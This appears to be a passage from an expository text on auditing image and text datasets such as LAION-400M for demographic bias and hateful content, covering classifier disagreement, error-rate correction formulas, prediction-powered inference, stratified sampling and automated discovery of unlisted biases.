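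A sample is enough to estimate the overall composition. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) drew about a million web addresses from the two largest parts of LAION-5B. They could retrieve 46 per cent of the images and found 79,902 usable faces in them. For the smaller of the two parts, with 37,331 faces, they calculated a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

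The choice of classifier made a much larger difference. Of two widely used programs run on the same faces, FairFace labelled 57 to 61 per cent as men, while DeepFace labelled more than 70 per cent as men. FairFace also labelled more people as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did. Running the programs on more faces would not have shown which was right.

The two programs agreed better on some associations. In both sets of results, women were over-represented among younger people and men among older people, though the shift came at age 30 with FairFace and 40 with DeepFace. They disagreed about Black women, who were under-represented according to DeepFace and slightly over-represented according to FairFace. When two classifiers give opposite results, an auditor can't justify reporting either one until people have checked them.

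Full coverage is most useful for rare combinations. Garcia and colleagues found only 823 Black women among the 35,347 people in their sample, and probably few if any of them had a crime word in the caption. A combination that occurs once in 100,000 boxes would occur about 2,000 times in the LAION-400M labels. Other researchers can also use the labels to answer new questions without repeating the labelling. Girrbach and colleagues compared the labels with the behaviour of models trained on the collection.

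Person labels can also correct a misleading caption count. More captions in LAION-400M mention China than any other country, and the United States comes third. But the researchers found a person with a clear gender label in only 24 per cent of the images whose captions mention China, compared with 36 per cent for the United States. Among images with such people, the United States comes first, India second and China fourth.

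### The dispute over labelling gender and race from appearance

Some researchers doubt that anyone should assign these labels. Prabhu and Birhane call classifying gender from a person's appearance "scientifically flawed" and warn of a high risk of systemic abuse. They still ran such classifiers on ImageNet to assess the extent of its ethical problems and to find out whether labelling by models was feasible. Wang and colleagues recommend deleting gender labels when nobody could determine the person's gender, and leave open whether any other gender labels are justified. The LAION-400M project's "unclear" category partly meets this recommendation.

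The two gender categories exclude non-binary people, as do those in older datasets such as CelebA. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) points out that CelebA's "Male" label records appearance, not how people identify. Girrbach and colleagues defend using two categories. They argue that a photograph can show clothes and hair but not a person's identity, and that a third category would rest on stereotypes about how non-binary people look. They add that current models rarely use such a category and that annotators chose it for less than 1 per cent of the people in FACET. They acknowledge that their decision contributes to the erasure of non-binary people from datasets.

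Racial categories are also inconsistent. "Black" and "White" refer to skin colour, "Southeast Asian" to a region and "Latino" to a culture. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) argues that such labels record an annotator's perception, and that datasets give a false impression of objectivity because their makers seldom explain how they chose the categories. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) cites evidence that annotators' own racial identity affects how they classify others, and that observers agree more about lighter-skinned people than about darker-skinned people. One dataset can therefore label a person "Black" when another would not.

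Girrbach and colleagues agree that race has no genetic basis and that their categories are partly arbitrary. They defend the categories by arguing that trained models already react to the visual cues that people associate with race, so researchers need to label those cues to find out where the models learned their stereotypes. For this purpose, the labels only need to match what people see. The argument justifies statements such as "people who look Middle Eastern appear more often with crime words", but not statements about how many Middle Eastern people are in the collection.

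The workers in Garcia and colleagues' study agreed less about six skin tones than about eight ethnic groups, so skin tone may not be a more objective label. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) describes another team that rejected skin tone as a substitute for race because lighting and shading affected the estimates too much and skin tone does not capture features such as hair texture.

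The keywords shaped what the race classifier learned. Girrbach and colleagues moved Iran from South Asia to the Middle East and left out Afghanistan and Israel, choices they call subjective. Some keywords do little to prevent mistakes. "Black" matches captions about black dresses, and if all three models labelled the woman in the dress as Black, her picture became a training example even though the caption didn't confirm the label. The method also ties each group to certain countries, and the researchers acknowledged that the strong links they later found between particular groups and regional sports and religions were partly to be expected.

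A list of 200 million people with their apparent race and gender could also help someone build tools for surveillance or profiling. The researchers forbid such uses and release the race and gender labels and the classifiers only on request, to people who accept their terms. Anyone can download the boxes and descriptions. This protection is incomplete because many of the public descriptions begin by calling the person a man or a woman, and some mention "traditional Middle Eastern attire". The restriction also makes auditing harder, since outsiders need the researchers' permission to check the labels behind the published percentages.

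### Labels from the people themselves

People can describe themselves more reliably than a stranger can, so Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI asked the people in their dataset, FHIBE, to state their own pronouns and ancestry. The dataset has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who agreed to take part, were paid and can withdraw their pictures at any time. Self-reported labels avoid the risk that an annotator will misgender someone, and they allow for more than two genders. FHIBE has six pronoun categories.

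Nobody could collect self-reported labels for the people in LAION-400M. Most captions do not name the people shown, so a researcher would first have to identify them, probably with face recognition, which is one of the abuses that critics of automatic labelling fear. Many would be impossible to reach, and those who replied would not be a random sample.

Collecting new images from volunteers would be very expensive. Xiang and colleagues spent an average of $10.75 on each of the 28,703 images they collected, plus about $450,000 on quality checks, legal work and software. At that price per image, matching the number of LAION-400M images that show people would cost about $1.2 billion. Auditors also could not use the new labels to learn about the images that existing models were trained on.

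Self-reported labels would not suit every question. A model trained on LAION-400M learns from a person's appearance and the caption, and has no access to the pronouns the person uses. For an auditor asking which associations the model could have learned, perceived gender is arguably the more relevant label. Self-reported gender matters more for finding out whom a system misgenders or whom a collection leaves out.

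Even a small self-reported dataset can show where an automatic labeller makes mistakes. An auditor could run the LAION-400M classifiers on FHIBE and compare the labels with what people said about themselves, for example to learn how often short-haired women are labelled as men. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* bans users from trying to identify the people and from training models on the images, except to detect or reduce bias. The error rates measured on FHIBE would probably be lower than those on web images, because people in FHIBE are usually closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the picture.

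## Detecting hateful text and correcting for the detector's errors

An auditor may also need to label what a text says about people. Word lists do this poorly, as the results for C4 showed, so auditors use detectors, which are classifiers that give each text a probability of being hateful. Hateful text is rare, so even a detector that seldom makes mistakes can give a misleading count of hateful texts.

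### Hate in LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en

Birhane and Prabhu, who had exposed the slurs in 80 Million Tiny Images, later worked with colleagues to test whether hateful captions are more common in a larger dataset (*Into the LAION's Den*, 2023). They took 100,000 captions from each file in two LAION image datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. The free program pysentimiento then gave each caption three probabilities: that it was hateful, that it was aimed at a specific target, and that it was aggressive.

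They summarised the results as the Hate Content Rate, the percentage of captions with a score above a chosen threshold:

$$\text{HCR}(t) = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(p_i > t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of captions in the sample, $p_i$ is the score of caption $i$, $t$ is the threshold, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298 per cent in LAION-400M and 0.344 per cent in LAION-2B-en, which is about 15 per cent higher. Birhane and colleagues report an increase of nearly 12 per cent because they cautiously compared the highest plausible rate for the smaller dataset with the lowest plausible rate for the larger one. The samples are too large for chance to plausibly explain the difference, and the larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold. Scaling up the LAION-400M result would have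 given an estimate of at most 7.1 million such captions in LAION-2B-en, but the sample from LAION-2B-en gave an estimate of 7.9 to 8.6 million.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse. But size alone can't raise the percentage of hateful text, because a larger random sample of the same web pages would contain the same share. The selection must have changed, and they suggest two explanations. LAION had lowered the minimum CLIP similarity between image and caption from 0.3 to 0.28, and it may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. An auditor could test the first explanation by recalculating the rate for only the pairs in LAION-2B-en that score above 0.3.

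The audit's finding about filters doesn't depend on that question. LAION supplied a score for how likely each picture was to be unsafe for viewing at work, and recommended a cut-off of 0.5. The classifier that produced the score used only the picture. Among the sampled pairs above the cut-off, pysentimiento rated 6.25 per cent of the captions as probably hateful, compared with 0.24 per cent of those below it. Few pictures score above the cut-off, so these figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions would pass the filter. Some of the captions that passed described sexual violence against women but accompanied an inoffensive picture. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering the text and the images together.

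All these rates depend on what pysentimiento classifies as hate. Its hate detector was trained to recognise misogyny and racism, so it may miss hatred of gay or disabled people. It gave a score of 0.902 to a political headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, and 0.967 to a sexual caption about a "slave" and a "mistress". Readers could disagree about whether either text is hateful. Birhane and colleagues published no error rates for the program on captions, and they knew of no research on how well it handles different varieties of English. They encouraged others to repeat the audit with other detectors.

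### Language models as detectors

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared newer detectors on a wider task. A detector had to decide whether a text contained hate, a stereotype or another bias against a group, and on which of nine grounds: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race, nationality, religion, social class or physical appearance. The researchers combined twelve existing English datasets into a collection of 46,781 texts, about 70 per cent of them biased.

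They tried two approaches. In prompting, a general language model with 8 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) receives written instructions and sometimes a few similar texts with the right answers. In fine-tuning, a much smaller model learns the task from thousands of labelled examples. The table shows the prompted models with ten examples each and two of the best fine-tuned models:

| Detector | Approach | F1 | Biased texts missed | Unbiased texts flagged | All grounds correct |
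|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Prompting | 75.2 | 35.9% | 18.6% | 48.6% |
| GLM-4 (9B) | Prompting | 87.0 | 2.3% | 77.5% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | Prompting | 87.4 | 7.5% | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Prompting | 88.8 | 4.6% | 55.7% | 64.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuning | 93.0 | 3.3% | 32.5% | 83.9% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | Fine-tuning | 93.8 | 4.7% | 22.5% | 83.4% |

The F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of biased texts that the detector finds. It looks high here mainly because most of the texts are biased. A program that flagged everything would find every biased text, be right 70 per cent of the time and score about 82. The large prompted models scored only slightly higher and wrongly flagged more than half of the unbiased texts.

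The fine-tuned models were trained and tested on text from the same twelve datasets, an advantage they would lose on a web corpus. DeBERTa-v2-XL scored a perfect 100 on one dataset about gender and occupations, which suggests it had learned that dataset's sentence structure. Llama Guard, which is designed to moderate chatbots, scored 0 on the same dataset but 90 on a collection of hateful posts. An auditor who used it to look for stereotypes would miss most of them.

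Detection was weakest for bias about nationality and physical appearance, and for texts that target people on two grounds at once. RoBERTa-large's miss rate was 44 percentage points higher for texts aimed at both gender and sexual orientation than for texts aimed at only one. An audit with this detector would therefore undercount hatred of lesbians, for example, even if its figures for women and for gay people were about right.

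The small models are also faster. The smallest version of RoBERTa took 13 milliseconds per text, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama took about 590. At those speeds, one copy of RoBERTa would process C4's 365 million documents in about 55 days, and one copy of Llama would take almost seven years. Both would take longer in practice because web pages are longer than the benchmark's texts.

Better models than these were available even in 2025. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses to estimate the daily share of views that goes to content breaking its rules. The paper compares several models with one trained reviewer, using experts' decisions as the right answers. In one policy area, GPT-5.4 found 8 percentage points fewer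 of the violations than the reviewer did but wrongly flagged 2.7 points fewer of the harmless items. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 points more of the violations and wrongly flagged 3.3 points more of the harmless items. Companies have since released stronger models, so an auditor can expect a good model to do about as well as a paid reviewer, at less than a tenth of the cost.

That is still not accurate enough for an auditor to use the raw counts. The reviewer in that comparison must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7 per cent of the harmless items, because GPT-5.4's rate was lower by that much. Test sets like Pinterest's probably contain many borderline cases. So does the 2025 benchmark, where an unbiased text may be a complaint about people who think every Black person is a criminal. Most web pages are easier to judge, so the auditor has to measure the error rates on the corpus under audit.

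### What errors do to a rare category

Two numbers describe a detector's errors: its false-positive rate and its sensitivity, which is the share of hateful documents that it flags. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of a corpus is hateful and that the detector has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In 100,000 documents, the result would be:

| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
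|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 995 | 1,395 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,505 | 98,605 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The audit would report that 1.395 per cent of the corpus is hateful, almost three times the true figure. If someone deleted every flagged document, 71 per cent of the documents removed would be harmless.

A more sensitive detector wouldn't help, because catching all 500 hateful documents would raise the reported rate to 1.495 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would lower the reported rate to 0.5 per cent, because about 100 false alarms would then offset the 100 hateful documents that the detector misses. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers concentrate on reducing false positives when the content is rare, as long as sensitivity stays acceptable. When the content is common, errors can instead make the reported rate too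 low. The detector in the example would overstate the amount of hate in any corpus where less than about 4.8 per cent of documents are hateful, and understate it above that level.

Comparisons between groups are even more vulnerable to the detector's errors. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the documents about a second group are also hateful, but the detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones instead of 1 per cent. The audit would report 2.39 per cent for this group and 1.395 per cent for the other, or 1.7 times as much hate against the second group, although the true rates are equal.

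Such differences in error rates do occur. Birhane and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate-speech classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as abusive much more often than other tweets. A detector may also flag a group's name if that name appeared mostly in insults in its training data. In either case, harmless texts by or about the group would raise its reported rate.

Even when the detector's error rates are equal for two groups, they make a real gap look smaller. If 0.5 per cent of the documents about one group and 1 per cent of those about another are hateful, and the false-positive rate is 1 per cent for both, the detector would flag 1.395 and 1.79 per cent, so a twofold difference would look like a 28 per cent difference. An auditor who finds similar rates for two groups therefore can't conclude that the true rates are similar.

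### Recovering the true rate

If the auditor knows both error rates, simple algebra removes their effect on the total. Let $\theta$ be the true share of hateful documents, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate. The detector flags a share $s$ of the hateful documents and a share $f$ of the rest, so the observed rate is

$$p = s\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (s-f)\theta$$

Subtracting $f$ from both sides and dividing by $s-f$ gives

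$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

For the example, this is (1.395 − 1) / (80 − 1) = 0.395 / 79, or 0.5 per cent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The formula corrects only the total, so the auditor still doesn't know which 995 of the 1,395 flagged documents are harmless.

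Applying the formula to the LAION audit gives very different results depending on the missing error rates. If pysentimiento had a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent on both datasets, the true rates would be about 0.12 and 0.18 per cent. Hateful captions would then be 47 per cent more common in the larger dataset, rather than 15 per cent. But if the false-positive rate were 0.2 per cent on LAION-400M and 0.246 per cent on LAION-2B-en, there would be no increase. Fewer than five extra false positives per 10,000 captions would account for the whole difference. Ruling this out requires checking captions from both datasets by hand.

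A small error in the estimated false-positive rate can also make the corrected figure badly wrong. Suppose people check 2,000 harmless documents and find that the detector flagged 20 of them. The estimated rate is 1 per cent, but another sample could easily have given 0.6 or 1.4 per cent. The corrected share of hateful documents could then be anything from about zero to 1 per cent. To narrow that range to a tenth of a percentage point in either direction, the auditor would need about 63,000 harmless documents checked. Uncertainty about the sensitivity matters far less, because it affects only the few hateful documents.

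*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police reports of road crashes for mentions of pregnancy, avoided this problem by correcting the count only within a preselected subset where relevant reports were far more common. About one report in 1,000 was relevant in the whole collection, so a corrected count for all of it would have been meaningless unless the classifier had almost no false positives. An auditor could likewise apply the correction only to documents that contain a group's name or a slur, but the corrected count would then leave out hateful documents that contain neither.

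The formula can make a comparison between groups less accurate if the auditor applies one group's error rates to both. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless documents about the first group and 2 per cent of those about the second. An auditor who used the first group's error rates for both would subtract 1 percentage point from each result. The corrected rates would be 0.5 and 1.76 per cent. The correction would therefore increase the overstatement of the second group's rate relative to the first from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 3.5.

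Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when one language model graded the answers of two others. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate ($s-f$) was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Using a single set of error rates for both models in that subject ranked the weaker one first with high confidence. Fiedler advises measuring error rates separately for each item compared, and treating corrected results with caution when $s-f$ is small, because dividing by it magnifies every other error. Fiedler studied the grading of models, but the same formula applies to a corpus audit with a separate figure for each group.

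### Combining hand labels with a detector's predictions

An auditor can avoid relying on error rates from elsewhere by drawing a random sample of the corpus and having people label it. A sample of 2,000 documents would contain about ten hateful ones. The estimated share of hateful documents would be unbiased but imprecise. Its standard error, the typical distance from the truth due to chance, would be 0.16 percentage points, giving a plausible range of about 0.2 to 0.8 per cent.

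The auditor also has the detector's predictions for the entire corpus, and may hope to use them to improve the estimate. A method called prediction-powered inference starts from the hand-labelled share and adjusts it according to how typical the sample is:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar{F}_{\text{corpus}} - \bar{F}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

$\bar{Y}_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the sample that people labelled hateful. The two $\bar{F}$ terms are the shares that the detector flags in the corpus and in the sample, and $\lambda$ is a weight. If the detector flags a larger share of the sample than of the corpus, the sample probably contains a larger share of hateful text too, so the formula lowers the estimate. Because the sample is random, this adjustment averages out to zero, so the detector doesn't bias the estimate, whatever its error rates are.

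The correction can make the estimate less precise, however. The original version of the method used a weight of 1, so it counted every surplus flag in the sample as a surplus hateful document. Suppose people label 12 of the 2,000 documents hateful (0.6 per cent) and the detector flags 34 (1.7 per cent), while it flags 1.395 per cent of the corpus. The sample's flag rate is then 0.305 percentage points too high. With a weight of 1, the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.295 per cent, which is further from the true 0.5 per cent than the estimate from the hand labels alone.

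Most of those surplus flags are false alarms. In the example corpus, 28.7 per cent of flagged documents and 0.1 per cent of unflagged ones are hateful, so a flag raises the probability of hate by about 0.29. This difference is also the best weight. It reduces the estimate only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.51 per cent. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give the general formula:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,F)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(F)}$$

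For each document, $Y$ is the human label and $F$ is the prediction. There are $n$ labelled documents and $N$ unlabelled ones. The covariance measures how closely labels and predictions vary together, and the variance measures how much the predictions vary. An auditor can estimate both from the labelled sample, but ten hateful documents give only a rough estimate.

For this detector and 2,000 checked documents, the unweighted version has a standard error of 0.23 percentage points, so it is less precise than the hand labels alone. The weighted version has a standard error of 0.14 points. The unweighted version was also less precise than hand labels in a real example from the original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which estimated deforestation in the Amazon from satellite images. With a deliberately crude model, it needed 40 labelled locations to reach a conclusion that hand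 labels alone supported with 35.

The gain from weighting is modest because the detector is mediocre at finding something so rare. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of hand labels needed by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between predictions and labels. In the example, $R^2$ is 0.23, so an auditor could match the precision of 2,000 hand labels with about 1,550. If the detector's false-positive rate were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, $R^2$ would be 0.64 and about 720 labels would be enough.

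### Choosing which documents to check

A detector is more useful for deciding what people should read. A random sample of 2,000 documents contains only about 28 flagged ones, although flagged documents include four-fifths of the hate. The auditor could instead check 300 flagged documents and 1,700 unflagged ones, find the share of hateful documents in each set, and combine the two shares in the proportions that the sets have in the corpus:

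$$\hat{\theta} = 0.01395 \times \text{share of flagged} + 0.98605 \times \text{share of unflagged}$$

The number of documents to read stays the same, but the standard error falls to 0.08 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 7,000 documents to achieve the same standard error.

| Method, with 2,000 checked documents | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correction formula, with error rates measured on a random sample | 0.29 |
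| Random sample plus unweighted predictions | 0.23 |
| Random sample, hand labels alone | 0.16 |
| Random sample plus weighted predictions | 0.14 |
| 300 flagged and 1,700 unflagged documents | 0.08 |

The last figure is approximate, because the 1,700 unflagged documents would contain only about two hateful ones, and finding none or four would change the estimate noticeably. An auditor still can't skip the unflagged documents, because the hateful text that the detector misses can only be found there.

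Pinterest uses a finer version of this approach. In Dobi and colleagues' system, an item's chance of selection depends on how many views it received and on its score from an existing safety model. The system then weights each selected item in inverse proportion to that chance, so risky items don't inflate the estimate. Its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone. When the researchers made the safety model less accurate in a simulation, the margin of error grew but the estimates remained correct on average.

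The same simulation shows that an auditor can favour high-scoring items too strongly. When the researchers raised the safety scores to the fourth power, 20 per cent of the sample broke the rules, but the margin of error was almost three times as wide as with the plain scores. The few low-scoring items in the sample had such large weights that each one could shift the whole estimate. Pinterest's figures measure views, which a corpus doesn't have, so an auditor would select documents by detector score alone, or give longer documents a higher chance of selection if the question is what share of the text is hateful.

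All these methods treat the human labels as correct. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers found 3.3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, and wrongly flagged 1.9 points fewer of the harmless items. One mistaken label can change an estimate based on ten hateful documents by a tenth, so it makes sense to have several people judge each document that any reviewer calls hateful.

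### Comparing groups with few labels

To compare hate against two groups, an auditor needs enough labelled documents about each. Researchers have studied shortages of labels mainly in audits of trained models, which check whether a model makes more mistakes for one group. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) gives an example in which a model correctly identifies 95 per cent of the positive cases in one group and 90 per cent in the other. One person in five belongs to the smaller group, and one in five in each group is a positive case. To measure the five-point gap to within one point, an auditor would need at least 96,000 labelled people.

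A newer method, Infairness, fills in the missing answers with estimates. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, tested it on a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries. Experts had read the records of only 416 patients, which left 26,925 without a confirmed answer. The method has three steps:

- For each group, it fits a formula to the labelled patients that predicts depression from the model's score and from other details such as age and insurance.
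- It uses this formula to estimate a probability of depression for every unlabelled patient.
- It calculates the model's accuracy and other measures for each group from these probabilities.

With the 416 labels alone, the model appeared to be 8.5 percentage points more accurate for non-white patients than for white ones (plausible range −0.6 to 17.6). The range includes zero, so an auditor could not have reported a difference. Infairness put the gap at 9.0 points (range 0.5 to 17.4). This range only just excludes zero, and the researchers tested many measures, so the evidence for a gap is still weak. The increase in precision is better established. Across the measures and groups they examined, the method reduced the variance (the square of the standard error) by up to 64 per cent.

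Gao and Gronsbell prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of labels grows, even if the formula in the first step describes the data poorly. In their simulations, an earlier method by Ji and colleagues lacked this property and was sometimes badly wrong. Infairness guarantees greater precision only if the formula is right, and it requires the labelled patients to be a random sample. A corpus auditor could adapt its calculation of the share of depressed patients in each group to estimate the share of hateful documents about each group, using the detector's score in place of the depression model's.

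### When a model also infers the group

Infairness takes each patient's group as known. In a corpus audit, a model often has to infer it, and those errors distort the comparison too. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) works out the effect for a system that proposes new drugs, where a classifier decides which molecules belong to a certain class and the researchers compare that class's share in two collections. If the classifier has the same error rates in both, the false positives cancel out when one share is subtracted from the other:

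$$p_1^* - p_2^* = (s-f)(p_1 - p_2)$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true shares, and the starred versions are the shares the classifier reports. The measured difference has the right sign but is too small.

The relative change from a group's baseline share is distorted more, because the false positives remain in the baseline that the auditor divides by. Suppose a group makes up 2 per cent of the people in an image collection and 6 per cent of those whose captions contain a crime word, a true increase of 200 per cent. A classifier that recognises 90 per cent of the group and wrongly assigns 2 per cent of everyone else to it would produce shares of 3.76 and 7.28 per cent, an increase of only 94 per cent. The same error rates would understate the increase even more for a smaller group.

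If the classifier makes more mistakes in one set of images than in the other, the audit can find an association that doesn't exist. Suppose the group's true share is 2 per cent in both sets, but the classifier wrongly assigns 5 per cent of other people to the group when the caption contains a crime word. The audit would show an increase of 78 per cent. The published associations between perceived race and crime words in LAION-400M could therefore be too low or too high, depending on which kind of error has the larger effect. To find out, the auditor must check the race labels separately in images with and without crime words.

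A text audit can misidentify both the group a post is about and whether the post is hateful. A slur may lead one model to classify a post as being about a particular group and another to classify it as hateful, even if the writer is quoting the slur to condemn it. The audit would then count the post as hate against that group because of a single word. To detect such linked errors, reviewers need to record both the group and the hatefulness of the same documents. Two separate samples would show how often each model is wrong, but not how often both are wrong about the same post.

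## Searching for biases that nobody listed in advance

An auditor who counts crime words or runs a hate-speech detector has decided in advance to look for crime or hate, and will miss other biases. Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that correcting a dataset requires knowing beforehand which sensitive features cause the bias, and having complete labels for those features and any proxies for them. She considers both conditions mostly out of reach for real datasets, and calls even knowing what to look at "a formidable hurdle".

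Hooker suggests using a model to find the items worth checking. Developers often compress a trained model, for example by deleting some of its internal numbers, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Hooker and her co-workers found that compression causes disproportionately many mistakes on rarer groups. An auditor can therefore run the original and compressed models on the same data and inspect the items where they disagree. This requires no list of suspected biases, but it mainly finds unusual items. A stereotype repeated in thousands of photographs is easy for a model to learn, so compression would probably not expose it.

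### Asking a language model what to look for

A language model can suggest features that the auditor would not have thought of. The tool presented in *GELDA* requires only the images and a short caption that fits all of them, such as "a photo of a bird". It then works in three steps:

- GPT-3.5 proposes ten categories in which such images differ, such as habitat, and five examples of each, such as "forest". The program repeats each request several times and keeps the most frequent answers.
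- GPT-3.5 decides whether each category concerns objects, such as furniture, or the whole image, such as its colour scheme.
- An object detector searches the images for the objects. For the other categories, BLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, picks the best of the five examples. The program records it only if it scores higher than the general caption.

The output is a table of how often each feature occurs. In a collection of car photographs, about 64 per cent of the cars looked brand new, and luxury brands appeared less often in car parks and at petrol stations than other brands did. The dataset had no annotations for either feature, so REVISE, which relies on existing annotations, could not have found these patterns.

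The drawback is lower accuracy. On three datasets that already had labels, BLIP's average AUC was between 0.70 and 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-3.5 missed some features that human annotators had recorded, and a few of its suggestions were useless, such as "circle" for the shape of a bird. The tool's makers conclude that it can't replace annotators. Today's models would do better at both tasks, but no short caption fits everything in LAION-400M, so an auditor of such a collection would have to apply the tool to one subset at a time, such as images whose alt text mentions nurses.

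### Finding themes in 200 million descriptions

Another approach is to let a program find recurring themes in the data. Girrbach and colleagues did this for the roughly 200 million descriptions of people that a vision-language model had written for LAION-400M. They converted each description into an embedding, then used sparse autoencoders, which are small neural networks, to break the embeddings into simpler parts.

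The individual numbers in an embedding rarely mean anything to a reader. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and must rebuild each embedding from just a few of them:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j d_j, \quad \text{with only about } K \text{ of the } a_j \text{ above zero}$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, $d_j$ is the pattern for feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature appears in the description. Girrbach and colleagues set $K$ to 20 or 32, while the dictionary had 16 to 64 times as many features as the embedding has numbers. With so few features available for each description, the network does best when each one captures a recurring theme, such as basketball, so researchers don't have to specify the themes in advance.

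The features have no names, so the researchers took 2,392 topics from two ready-made lists, one from Google and one that news organisations use. They converted the topic names into embeddings as well, and linked each feature to the five most similar topics. They then counted how often each feature occurred in descriptions of 14 groups, which combined two genders with seven categories of perceived race. The probability that a description concerns both group $i$ and topic $t$ is

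$$P(i,t) = \sum_j P(i \mid F_j)\,P(t \mid F_j)\,P(F_j)$$

where $F_j$ means that feature $j$ is active. Finally, they ranked the topics for each group by PMI. These are some of the top 20 topics for six of the groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Black men | Basketball, American football, assault, injury |
| Middle Eastern men | Islam, firearms and weapons, military service, drought |
| Southeast Asian men | Buddhism, labour market, waste management |
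| Latino women | Lamborghini, women's rights, eating disorders |
| White men | Male impotence, ice hockey, ageing, management |
| White women | Beauty pageants, contraception, flowers, weddings |

Girrbach and colleagues see the general topics for white people, such as ageing and flowers, as a sign that white people are the default in the dataset. The highest score for white men was 0.62, compared with 2.10 for South Asian men, but such scores aren't comparable between groups. If white men made up 30 per cent of the people, they could appear with any topic at most 3.3 times as often as expected, whereas a group that made up 1 per cent could appear up to 100 times as often.

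The autoencoder can find any theme, but the names come from a fixed list, so a theme missing from the list gets the nearest available name. One of the top topics for Southeast Asian people was named after the programming language Java, and the researchers discarded it because the theme was actually the island. For Black women, the top 20 included "curling", "hoop (rhythmic gymnastics)" and "rings (artistic gymnastics)", which the researchers' summary lists as "sports/gymnastics". These names seem more likely to come from descriptions of curly hair and hoop earrings. The researchers could not explain why "volcanic eruption" was on the same list. An auditor can investigate such cases by reading the descriptions in which the feature is strongest.

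The rankings also depended on technical choices. The researchers grouped similar topics, such as "basketball" and "basketball equipment", but the scores changed with how similar two topics had to be to share a group. They therefore repeated the calculation with 20 different thresholds and added up each topic's scores. They also trained 24 autoencoders with different settings and averaged the results, so a topic is unlikely to rank highly because of one odd run. But all 24 used the same descriptions, embedding model and topic list, so averaging could not remove a mistake like the one with "Java".

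### Working back from a trained model

Some tools look for biases in a trained model, and the auditor can then try to trace those biases to the data. Many start from the model's mistakes. Bias-to-Text (B2T), for example, captions the images that a classifier got wrong and extracts keywords from the captions. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* presents D3M, which found colour and co-occurrence biases in ImageNet without group labels.

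Tools that look for bias in a classifier's mistakes can miss it if the test images have the same skew as the training images. Suppose everyone who wears glasses in a dataset is blond and nobody else is. A classifier trained to detect glasses could learn to detect blond hair instead and still get every test image right.

Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025), in *CUBIC*, avoid this problem by testing words instead of looking for mistakes. The auditor supplies images in two classes, such as people with and without glasses. The program trains a simple classifier on their CLIP embeddings, which amounts to drawing a flat boundary between the two classes. CLIP represents images and texts in the same space, so the program can check on which side of the boundary a phrase pushes an embedding. It compares "person" with "person, blond hair" and calculates

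$$\cos \alpha_C = \vec{n} \cdot \frac{f_T(L, C) - f_T(L)}{\lVert f_T(L, C) - f_T(L) \rVert}$$

where $f_T$ is CLIP's text network, $L$ is a word that fits every image ("person"), and $C$ is the concept ("blond hair"). The arrow $\vec{n}$ has length 1 and points straight across the boundary. A score near 1 or −1 means that the concept pushes strongly towards one of the classes. The program scores about 160,000 concepts from the captions of web images, so nobody has to suspect blond hair beforehand. Another model then removes concepts that belong to the task, such as "sunglasses".

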